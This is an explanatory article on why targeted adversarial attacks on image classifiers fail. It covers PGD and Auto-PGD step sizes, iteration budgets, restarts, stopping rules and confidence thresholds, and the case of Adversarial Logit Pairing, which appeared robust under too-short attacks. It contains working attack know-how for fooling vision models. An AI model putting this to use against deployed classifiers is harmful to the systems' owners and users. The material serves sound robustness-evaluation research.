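# Why targeted attacks on image classifiers fail: iteration budgets, hard-to-reach classes, and telling robustness from search failure

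## What a targeted attack does and what its failure can mean

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

A targeted attack tries to produce an adversarial example that the classifier gives a particular wrong label. The attacker chooses this label, called the target class, in advance and adjusts the image in small steps to make the classifier output it. For example, if the target for a photograph of a German shepherd is "teapot", getting the classifier to output another breed of dog does not count. People run these attacks mostly to measure robustness, meaning how hard it is to make a model err. Attacks often end without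 reaching the target, but this can happen for several quite different reasons, so it does not by itself show that the model is robust.

### From pixels to a label

Write the image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has $d = 3{,}072$. From $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

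$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The number $p_i(x)$ is the model's confidence in class $i$. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest confidence because softmax preserves order. For example, if three classes have logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, their confidences are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so the model predicts the first class with only modest confidence. On ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes, the predicted class can have a confidence far below 50%.

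Call the correct label of the unmodified image the source class $y$ and the label that the attacker wants the target class $t$. The target margin of a modified image $x'$ is

$$m_t(x') = z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x')$$

and the attack has succeeded when this number is positive.

The attacker needs a limit, since otherwise pasting in a photograph of a teapot would do. The usual limit is a number ε, the most by which any pixel value may differ from the original:

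$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } j \,\}$$

This perturbation set limits the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that change. Papers usually state the limit, ε, on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight levels in either direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also uses two other distances, the number of altered pixels and the Euclidean distance. A failed attack can mean the same things under all three.

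### The search

The attack needs some $x'$ in $S(x)$ with a positive target margin. The predicted label is a poor guide to where that might be, because it stays constant while the pixels move and then flips all at once. So the attacker chooses a loss $L(x', t)$ that changes gradually and falls as the image gets closer to the target label, and solves

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', t)$$

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for gradient-based attacks in general and gives two typical losses. One is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_t(x')$. The other is the logit loss, which is the target margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates success from failure. With ten classes, a value below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees success, since the target class then has more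 than half the confidence, but the attack can also succeed at a value only a little below $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

The standard way of doing the minimising is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\!\left( x^{(k)} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left( \nabla L(x^{(k)}, t) \right) \right)$$

At each iteration, the attack computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss, then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then puts the result back into the perturbation set. For the set above, if a value is more than ε from the original, below 0 or above 1, the projection resets it to the nearest allowed value. The next iteration begins from the new image. The run starts at $x$ itself or at a random point of $S(x)$, and it ends when the image passes the success test or the iteration budget runs out.

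*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the same update with a plus sign and the correct label in place of the target. This version is an untargeted attack, because it raises the loss on the correct label without steering the image toward any particular class. Both versions assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradients.

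### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns any label other than the source class. Every targeted success on a correctly classified image is therefore also an untargeted success, but an untargeted success may not reach the target, so targeted attacks are harder for the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. To resist them on ImageNet, a model must ensure that no allowed perturbation produces any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas resisting an attack with a randomly drawn target only requires ruling out that one label.

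Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) show how much this matters in practice in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They ran both kinds of attack on the same ImageNet networks, which had been trained for robustness using ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images), a denoising architecture, or their own method, which penalises a jagged loss surface.

| Network | ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random target |
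|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearization | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearization | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At ε = 4/255, the untargeted attack lowers these networks' accuracy by 26 to 31 percentage points, but the last column alone would suggest that they are close to invulnerable. At 16/255, the random-target attack still fails more often than it succeeds, even though the networks classify fewer than one image in twelve correctly under the untargeted attack.

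Random targets are nonetheless common on ImageNet, for a decent reason. Athalye and Carlini's team argue that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much, so forcing an image into an arbitrary class is a better test of an attack. But it is a problem to use the same number as evidence for a defence. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which introduced the denoising architecture, followed the convention and drew its white-box targets uniformly at random. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) object that advice about how to evaluate attacks does not carry over to showing that a defence is secure.

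Such results are easier to interpret if you know how the attacker chose the target and what the paper measured. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an average case, in which the target is a random wrong label, from a best case and a worst case, in which they attack every wrong label and report the easiest or the hardest. An image can leave its source class without reaching the target, so accuracy under a targeted attack and the targeted success rate need not add up to 100%. In the test by Engstrom and colleagues, the attack reached the target on 98.6% of images and the classifier was still right on 0.6%, so the other 0.8% received a third label.

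An untargeted attack is easier in theory, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack left one adversarially trained network at 55.26% accuracy, and a round of targeted attacks on every class lowered it to 49.79%. So for at least 5 images in every 100, an adversarial example existed that the untargeted attack had missed.

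### What success proves and failure does not

One image is enough to show that a target class can be reached. However the attacker found it, anyone can check that the classifier assigns it the target label and that no pixel changed by more than ε. Showing that the class is unreachable requires proving that $m_t(x') \le 0$ for *every* $x'$ in the perturbation set, and a failed run tests only a few of them. A thousand steps of PGD visit about a thousand points, whereas a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 has up to $17^{3072}$ perturbed versions, because each of its 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels.

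A toy case from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, shows how alike the two situations can look. The input is a single number, the classifier is linear, and there are three classes, of which class 0 is correct. To put figures on it, let the attacker shift the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

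Class 1 never overtakes class 0 in this range; the difference between them peaks at −0.5, at δ = 1. Class 2 does overtake class 0, with a difference of +0.5 at δ = −1. An untargeted attack that climbs whichever difference is larger moves left and finds class 2 if it starts to the left of zero. If it starts to the right, it follows class 1 up to δ = 1 and stops there, with the label still 0. A targeted attack aimed at class 1 stops at the same point with the same label. The targeted attack fails because no point in the range is labeled class 1, whereas the untargeted attack misses an adversarial example at the other end of the interval. With random starting points, the untargeted attack fails half the time, and a second try raises its chance of success only to 75%.

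The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, as Gowal and colleagues put it, because a weak attack finds fewer adversarial examples than exist. The limit may be loose. Records of how long an attack took have the same limitation. The experiments in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran PGD for 20 steps and logged the step at which each image first fooled the model. An ordinarily trained network failed at once, while many images still had not fooled the network with the strongest adversarial training after all 20 steps. These records are enough to tell the networks apart, but they can't show whether an image that hadn't fooled the model by step 20 would have done so at step 25 or never.

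A failed run is some evidence of robustness, and repeated failures of a good attack can be much stronger evidence. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which suggests that another restart would have changed little on those networks. They add that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, and gradients worked well on their networks. Elsewhere, failed attacks have often been misleading. Defensive distillation, an early defence, appeared to cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, they found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attack without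 removing the adversarial images. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. Given that history, an attack that fails on a new defence is at least as likely to have failed because the attack is weak as because the defence is robust.

### Four explanations of a failed run

When a run ends without success, at least one of these is true.

1. The class is out of reach for this image at this ε. No image in the perturbation set receives the target label, so a better attack would have failed as well. This is a fact about one image and one ε, and a larger ε or another photograph of the same kind of object may give a different answer.

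2. The model can never output the class, for any input at all. The cause then lies in the output layer (a mask that switches the label off would be a simple case), and raising ε does not help.

3. The search failed. An image with the target label exists in the perturbation set and the attack did not find it, because it stopped early, followed a misleading gradient or got stuck as in the toy example.

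4. The success test was wrong or too strict. A rule that demands 99% confidence records a failure for an image that the model already assigns to the target at 51%. Code can also throw successes away: Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image of a run even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

The explanations can overlap. An attack may combine a poor search with too strict a test, and a class that the model never outputs can't be reached from any image. But testing each explanation requires different evidence, some of which is much easier to gather than the rest.

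A faulty success test shows up in the logits of the images the run passed through. If the target margin was positive at any of them, the class was within reach and the recorded failure is wrong. A single input that gets the target label is enough to disprove the suspicion that a model never outputs that class, and an ordinary photograph of the class will usually do. Confirming the suspicion requires an argument about the output layer that covers all inputs. The question is worth settling early because a popular sanity check depends on it. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, and that one that does not is broken. For a targeted attack, this holds only if the model can output the target class.

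Search failure is easy to prove once another method finds the missed image. Until then, there may be warning signs, such as a crude one-step attack outperforming an iterative one. Athalye's team listed five such signs, and other researchers began using them as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case. Pintor's group, who built six automatic indicators, likewise say that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the six is triggered.

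Showing that a class is out of reach requires a proof over the whole perturbation set, which clean diagnostics do not provide. In the toy example, the proof is one line of arithmetic, since $-1 + 0.5\,\delta$ stays negative for every allowed δ. A real network requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove such a statement for all the images in the set at once. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that even networks of modest size often took too much computation to verify.

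## Setting the iteration budget and the stopping rule

Proving that a classifier is robust takes so much computation that most people who test one rely on attacks, and they have to decide in advance how long each run may last. The iteration budget caps the number of steps, while the stopping rule determines when a run may end sooner and whether it counts as a success. A bad choice of either can make attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

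### Step size, step count and ε

In PGD, each pixel value moves by the step size α at every iteration, unless the projection limits the move. Moving from the original value to the edge of the perturbation set takes ε/α steps, and moving from one edge to the other takes 2ε/α. At ε = 8/255, these distances take 4 and 8 steps with a step size of 2/255, and 8 and 16 steps with a step size of 1/255. A 10-step run at the smaller step size therefore cannot move a pixel from one edge to the other.

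This matters most for runs that start at a random point. Suppose reaching the target label requires a certain pixel to be at the upper edge of its allowed range. Starting from the original image, the pixel gets there in 8 steps of 1/255. From a uniformly random start, it is anywhere from 0 to 16 levels away, and in 6 cases out of 16 it is more than 10 levels away. In those cases, a 10-step run can't reach the edge even if the gradient points the right way at every step.

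Raising ε without changing the other settings causes a similar problem. Ten steps of 2/255 can cross the set at ε = 8/255 but not at 16/255, where crossing takes 16 steps. The curve of success rate against ε may then flatten at large ε only because the runs are too short. Scaling the step size α with ε avoids this. The experiments in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), which limit the Euclidean size of the change, run the attack with step sizes of both ε/4 and ε/10. Ten steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the set, but ten steps of ε/10 only get from the centre to the edge.

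The crossing time is only a minimum, because the best direction for one pixel can change as the others move. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, give 20, 50 or even 100 steps as typical for robustness tests. With a step of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, a crossing takes 8 steps, so these budgets allow 2.5 to 12.5 crossings.

Large steps cross the set quickly but search it coarsely. Starting from the original image with a step of 2/255, a pixel can only take the offsets −8, −6, −4 and so on up to 8. If the loss is lowest at +3, the pixel bounces between +2 and +4. When every pixel behaves like this, the run may return to an image it has already visited. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, so the run then repeats the same loop until the budget runs out. The attack in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early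 in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) checks for such loops, ends the run when it finds one, and can use the remaining steps for a new random start.

### Auto-PGD's schedule

A fixed step size has to be a compromise across the whole run. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that starts with very large steps and shrinks them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations.

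The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the set in one move. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD examines the stretch since the previous checkpoint and halves the step size in either of two cases:

- fewer than 75% of the updates improved the loss, or
- the step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the best image found so far. Each update adds a quarter of the previous movement, as momentum, to three quarters of the new one.

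Auto-PGD reaches its first checkpoint after 22% of the budget, so it starts with a long phase of large steps. The intervals then shrink, and in a 100-iteration run the remaining checkpoints fall at iterations 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. Even if Auto-PGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size reaches the common value of 2/255 only after iteration 57.

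The step-size schedule stretches with the budget, so the result of a 50-iteration run can't be read off a longer run at iteration 50. By that point, a 100-iteration run has halved its step size at most twice, while a 50-iteration run may have halved it seven times. Croce and Hein tried budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations and found that runs with larger budgets improved more slowly at first but ended with better losses. Runs of 1,000 iterations with a fixed step size tended to level off at worse losses for all seven step sizes tried, from ε/100 to 2ε.

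Across 43 defended models, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD at equal budgets. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32, 37 or 35 models, depending on the loss. On average, it lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the fixed-step version that most often did best. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did not win had gradient masking, and on those a fixed step of 2ε worked best. In contrast, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that Auto-PGD was often, but not always, weaker than fixed-step PGD. Both comparisons measure accuracy under attack rather than success on a chosen target. If one method fails on an image and target pair, it makes sense to try the other before concluding that the target can't be reached.

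### What restarts can tell you

More steps help a run that is still making progress, and restarts help one that is stuck. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), for example, raising the number of steps to 100 without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9%. He tested 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about three points either way, so the restarts may not account for the whole difference.

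A few extra restarts may change very little when comparing models. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, the rankings of 20 image encoders after one restart and after five had a correlation above 0.97. But stable averages are little help in determining whether an attack can make a model classify a particular photograph as a teapot.

For a single image and target, simple statistics give a limit on what repeated failure shows. If one restart succeeds with probability $q$, then $n$ independent restarts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

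$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 14% after 20 failures, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. So 20 failures are compatible with an attack that works about one time in eight. In a second toy example from Gowal and colleagues, ordinary PGD with two restarts finds the adversarial example only 25% of the time, or about 13% per restart. At that rate, 20 restarts would all fail about 6% of the time.

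The bound applies to one attack with fixed settings and does not limit the probability that the target class is reachable. If the gradients lead away from the target everywhere, $q$ can be zero even though the perturbation set contains an image with the target label, and no number of restarts will find that image. More restarts also don't make up for runs that are too short to reach the target. Each restart must be a new random start on the same image and target, so failures on different targets can't be counted together.

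An attack can easily break that last condition when it spreads its restarts over several classes. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues picks a new target at each restart and divides the restarts among the targets to keep total computation comparable with ordinary PGD. With 20 restarts and nine targets, each target gets two. Two failures bound the success chance on that target at 78%, which is too loose to be of much use.

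### Counting the cost

The total number of steps per image is the steps per run times the starts per target times the number of targets. AutoAttack, the standard group of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, includes a targeted Auto-PGD that takes 100 steps toward each of the nine classes the model scores highest after the correct label. That makes 900 steps per image with one start per target, or 18,000 with 20. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999, and covering them all would take 99,900 steps with one start each, or about two million with 20.

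The number of passes through the network is a better unit for comparing different attacks than the number of steps, because some steps take more computation than others. A forward pass computes the logits and a backward pass computes a gradient, so a PGD step needs one of each. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the FAB attack needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each restart. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) added up the passes for AutoAttack and for their own method, MALT.

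| Attack on one image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 5,000 | 0 |
| AutoAttack in total | 7,827 | 1,900 |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 |

MALT uses 100 backward passes to choose its nine targets, then runs the same targeted Auto-PGD. In total it needs 1,900 forward and backward passes, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. If a forward pass takes as long as a backward pass, as Melamed and colleagues assume, MALT should be about five times faster, which is consistent with their timings on ImageNet. Both totals are for running the whole procedure, but MALT stops at the first target it reaches, so it uses the most passes on images that are hard to attack.

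An attack can also save computation by doing less in each iteration. Hou and colleagues noticed that after the first few iterations, the image changes so little that much of the network repeats nearly the same calculation. In an adversarially trained network, the inputs to each layer then changed by about 1% or less per iteration, compared with up to about 10% in an ordinary network. Their Spiking-PGD recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set fraction and otherwise reuses the old output. Reusing outputs would normally cut off the gradient, so the attack substitutes an approximate one.

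Hou and colleagues tested Spiking-PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, using the computation in 20 full steps as the reference. With the same amount of computation, it lowered accuracy further than three ordinary iterative attacks, which had to take fewer steps to stay within the budget. The advantage was largest at small budgets. However, the attacks were untargeted, and Hou and colleagues measured computation as the share of layer computations carried out in full, so the reported reduction need not match the reduction in running time.

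The claim about using Spiking-PGD during training needs more caution. According to the text, one setting nearly matches ordinary adversarial training with under 30% of the computation, but the results table lists 44% for that setting. Another setting used 28% but lost about five points of accuracy under attack. For a targeted evaluation, Spiking-PGD could be a low-compute first pass. Any success needs checking with a full forward pass, since the reused outputs are approximate, and any failure needs retesting with a full attack before it is strong evidence of robustness.

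### When should a run stop?

The rule that takes the least compute is to stop at the first step where the target margin is positive, which is enough to measure the targeted success rate. The margin may be very small, though. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) gives an untargeted example in which a goose is classified as an albatross with 48.57% confidence against 48.51% for goose, a logit lead of about 0.001. Saving such an image as an ordinary file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which may undo the change of class. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted successes only after rounding. PGD avoids the problem if it starts at the original image and moves in whole levels, but a random start usually puts it between levels.

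A fixed number of steps suits comparisons between models or attacks, since every run uses the same amount of compute and has the same chance to improve. It also shows how high the target's score can rise after the label has changed. The evaluator should test the image from every step, not just the last.

With a confidence threshold, the run continues until the classifier predicts the target class with at least a set level of confidence. This suits attacks on systems that act only on confident predictions. Labib and colleagues use this rule in a targeted version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and steps toward it. Their main experiments require 95% confidence within 100 steps.

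Carlini and Wagner's parameter κ sets a required logit lead instead. Their attack has no fixed ε and looks for the smallest change that works by solving

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(-m_t(x'),\, -\kappa\big)$$

While the target margin $m_t$ is below κ, the second term pushes the attack to raise it. Once the margin reaches κ, that term is constant, so only the size of the change affects the objective. With κ = 0, the attack looks for an image right at the boundary, which is useful for measuring how small a successful change can be.

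The weight $c$ balances the two terms, and an attack that uses one fixed value can fail simply because that value is too small. In a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but produced larger changes to the image. The attack therefore searches for the smallest $c$ that works. When choosing their loss function, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. This was more than they usually needed, since their optimiser came within 5% of its best value in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

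Higher values of κ are for transfer, which means using adversarial examples made on one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that fooled the second network rose steadily and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that share took κ = 40.

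### How much is 99% confidence?

A confidence threshold sounds like the same demand on every model, but the required logit lead depends on the other classes. Suppose the target leads each of $n$ equally strong rivals by a margin $m$ and all remaining classes are negligible. Its confidence is then

$$p = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln n$$

| Equal rivals | Lead needed to win the label | Lead needed for 50% | Lead needed for 99% |
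|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 9 | above 0 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 99 | above 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 999 | above 0 | 6.9 | 11.5 |

If the target class's logit is 5 higher than every other class's, its confidence is 99.3% with one other class but only 13% with 999 others that have equal logits. With those 999 classes, even a lead of 8 gives only 75%, so a stopping rule of 99% confidence would count the run as a failure although the target is far ahead of every other class.

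On a model with 1,000 classes, a target margin below 4.6 can never give 99% confidence, and one above 11.5 always does. Between these limits, whether confidence reaches 99% depends on how the other logits are spread. A margin of about 11.5 is needed only when the other logits are all equal, which is rare.

An attack can reach the target label while the classifier's confidence in it is still low. In experiments by Labib and colleagues on ImageNet, attacks that required only the target label took an average of 23 steps and ended with an average confidence of 35%. Requiring 90% confidence raised the average to 29 steps and made the change to the image about 40% larger. The success rate fell only from 99% to 98%, but this attack had no fixed ε limiting how much it could change the image. With a tight ε, an attack may reach the target label but not the required confidence.

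The cap on steps can have the same effect. At the 95% confidence threshold, the attack on a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, took an average of 67 of the 100 allowed steps and succeeded on 89% of images. A reader can't tell from that success rate alone whether the attack never reached the target label on the other 11% or reached it with too little confidence.

The effect of a confidence threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in Carlini and Wagner's ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, about 83 times as much. Relative to that scale, a lead of 4.6 in the distilled network is equivalent to a lead of 0.055 in the ordinary one. With only two classes, however, a lead of 4.6 gives 99% confidence and a lead of 0.055 gives 51%. A fixed κ has the same weakness, so neither rule guarantees that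 the target class will lead by the same relative margin on two different models.

It is therefore better to log three numbers for each run than a single verdict:

- **The first winning step**, or a note that there was none. This decides whether the class was within reach. For fixed-step PGD, it also gives the result for any shorter budget; for Auto-PGD, a shorter budget needs its own run.
- **The best target margin** at any step. If the target never won, this shows how close it came, and a later loss of ground cannot hide it.
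- **The final confidence** in the target class. This shows whether the last image meets a threshold, including one that somebody chooses later.

Suppose an ImageNet run with a 99% confidence threshold stops after 100 steps. The target class first became the top prediction at step 31, the best margin was 8.2, and the final confidence was 78%. The run missed its threshold, but it should count toward the targeted success rate, and more steps might still raise the confidence. If the target class had never become the top prediction and the best margin had been −0.3, the run would also be marked "failed", but we wouldn't know whether the class was reachable at all.

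## When the attack was stopped too early

An attack that ends just short of the target label may have needed only a few more steps. In 2018, stopping too early distorted the evaluation of a defence for ImageNet classifiers. The defence looked like the strongest available until another team ran the attack for longer and brought the released model's accuracy almost to zero.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

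Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an addition to adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a photograph and its attacked version the same label. Adversarial Logit Pairing, or ALP, also pulls the logits of the two pictures together, by minimising

$$J + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

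Here $J$ is the usual training loss, $x_i$ is a clean image, $\tilde{x}_i$ is its attacked version, and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. The pairing term was meant to make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore the attacker's noise.

Kannan and colleagues reported that an Inception-v3 network with ALP classified 27.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly under targeted attack at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. A ResNet-101 with ALP reached 30.2%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, some with a random target and some aimed at the class the model considered least likely. Four of the attacks took only a single gradient step, and the other four took at most 10 steps of no more than 2/255 each. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 20 levels, too few to cross a perturbation set 32 levels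 wide.

Keeping the attack short made sense during training because every training image needs a fresh attack. Using 10 steps makes training take roughly ten times as much computation, and the ImageNet runs already took about six days on 53 graphics processors. But an evaluation only has to attack each test image once, after training, so computation is a much weaker reason to keep the attack short there.

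Engstrom and colleagues started with the code Kannan's team had published, which ran the attack for 20 steps by default. When they raised this to 100, accuracy fell significantly, although they give no figure. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. This attack reached its random target on 98.6% of images and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted version reduced it to 0.1%. An undefended network also fell to roughly 0% accuracy at this ε, so ALP had added no robustness they could measure.

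### Slower, but not safer

To see why the short attack had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a surface around individual test images. They moved away from each image along the sign of the gradient, which is the direction a PGD step follows, and along a random pattern of +1s and −1s across the pixels. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower close to the image than the ordinary network's, and its surface was bumpier.

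A plot like this covers only two directions out of more than a hundred thousand, so it is weak evidence alone. Engstrom and colleagues also recorded the loss at every step of an attack. On the ALP network, the loss took more steps to reach the level at which the label changed, but it eventually reached it. They report that this held generally across their test images.

Bumps can slow PGD down even when they don't block it, because they can flip the sign of a pixel's gradient from one step to the next, so that its moves partly cancel. A gentle slope alone does not shorten the steps. Suppose a pixel has to travel 16 levels in steps of 2, and the gradient points the right way 60% of the time. The pixel then gains an average of 0.4 levels per step, so it needs about 40 steps instead of 8. After 10 steps it has covered only 4 levels. If the evaluator stops there, the network seems to resist the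 attack, though continuing to 100 steps would show that it is an ordinary vulnerable network.

The pairing term may even encourage such bumps, because it is low whenever the training attack fails to change the logits. The attack can fail because the network is robust across the whole perturbation set, or merely because the loss surface is hard for a short attack to follow. Engstrom and colleagues point to two further departures from standard adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbation an untargeted attack can find. ALP also trains on clean images, and its training attacks were targeted, which made them easier to resist.

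### Which model did they test?

Kannan's team acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore belong to different networks, the first an Inception-v3 and the second the ResNet that Engstrom's team attacked, so the gap does not show the effect of extra steps on a single model. The change from 20 to 100 steps is the cleaner comparison because the model and the code stayed the same, but there is no published number for it.

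In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) evaluated another model that Kannan's team had released, adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also trained several networks themselves. They attacked 1,000 test images at ε = 16/255 with random targets and measured how often the classifier was still right.

| Training | No attack | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 restarts |
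|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ALP, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only attacked images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only attacked images, with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released ALP model has the highest accuracy of the six under the 10-step attack but the second lowest under the strongest attack, so the 10-step results are a poor basis for choosing among these models. Part of its lead under the 10-step attack comes from its higher accuracy on clean images, since it started from a network trained on full ImageNet.

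Mosbach and colleagues raised the step size along with the number of steps, so the fall from 31.8% to 10.0% reflects both changes. Restarts alone account for the further fall to 3.6%. The small step count was therefore not the only reason this model appeared robust, and an evaluator who had only added more steps of 2/255 might have stopped with a figure that was still too high.

Despite the 0.6% result, Mosbach and colleagues do not entirely dismiss ALP. They object that Engstrom's team tested only one model, which was trained with ALP but computed its classification loss only on clean images, whereas Kannan's team mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. In the table, ALP adds about four points when half of the training images are attacked, and almost nothing when all of them are. Under untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, a network with ALP kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with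 7.3% for one trained with half of its images attacked. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains were real robustness or the remaining effect of a distorted loss surface.

They found much clearer failures in two methods from the same paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, a network with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under an untargeted attack with the default 40 steps. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 much larger steps, and to 5.0% with 10,000 restarts of that attack. An adversarially trained network went from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same sequence of attacks. An accuracy figure that barely changes under a stronger search was probably close to the truth, but if accuracy keeps falling sharply as the search gets stronger, even the last figure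 may be too high.

Pintor and colleagues list two other defences whose inventors got misleading results because they stopped PGD too early, after only 7 steps in one case and 10 in the other.

### Attacks made on one model and tried on another

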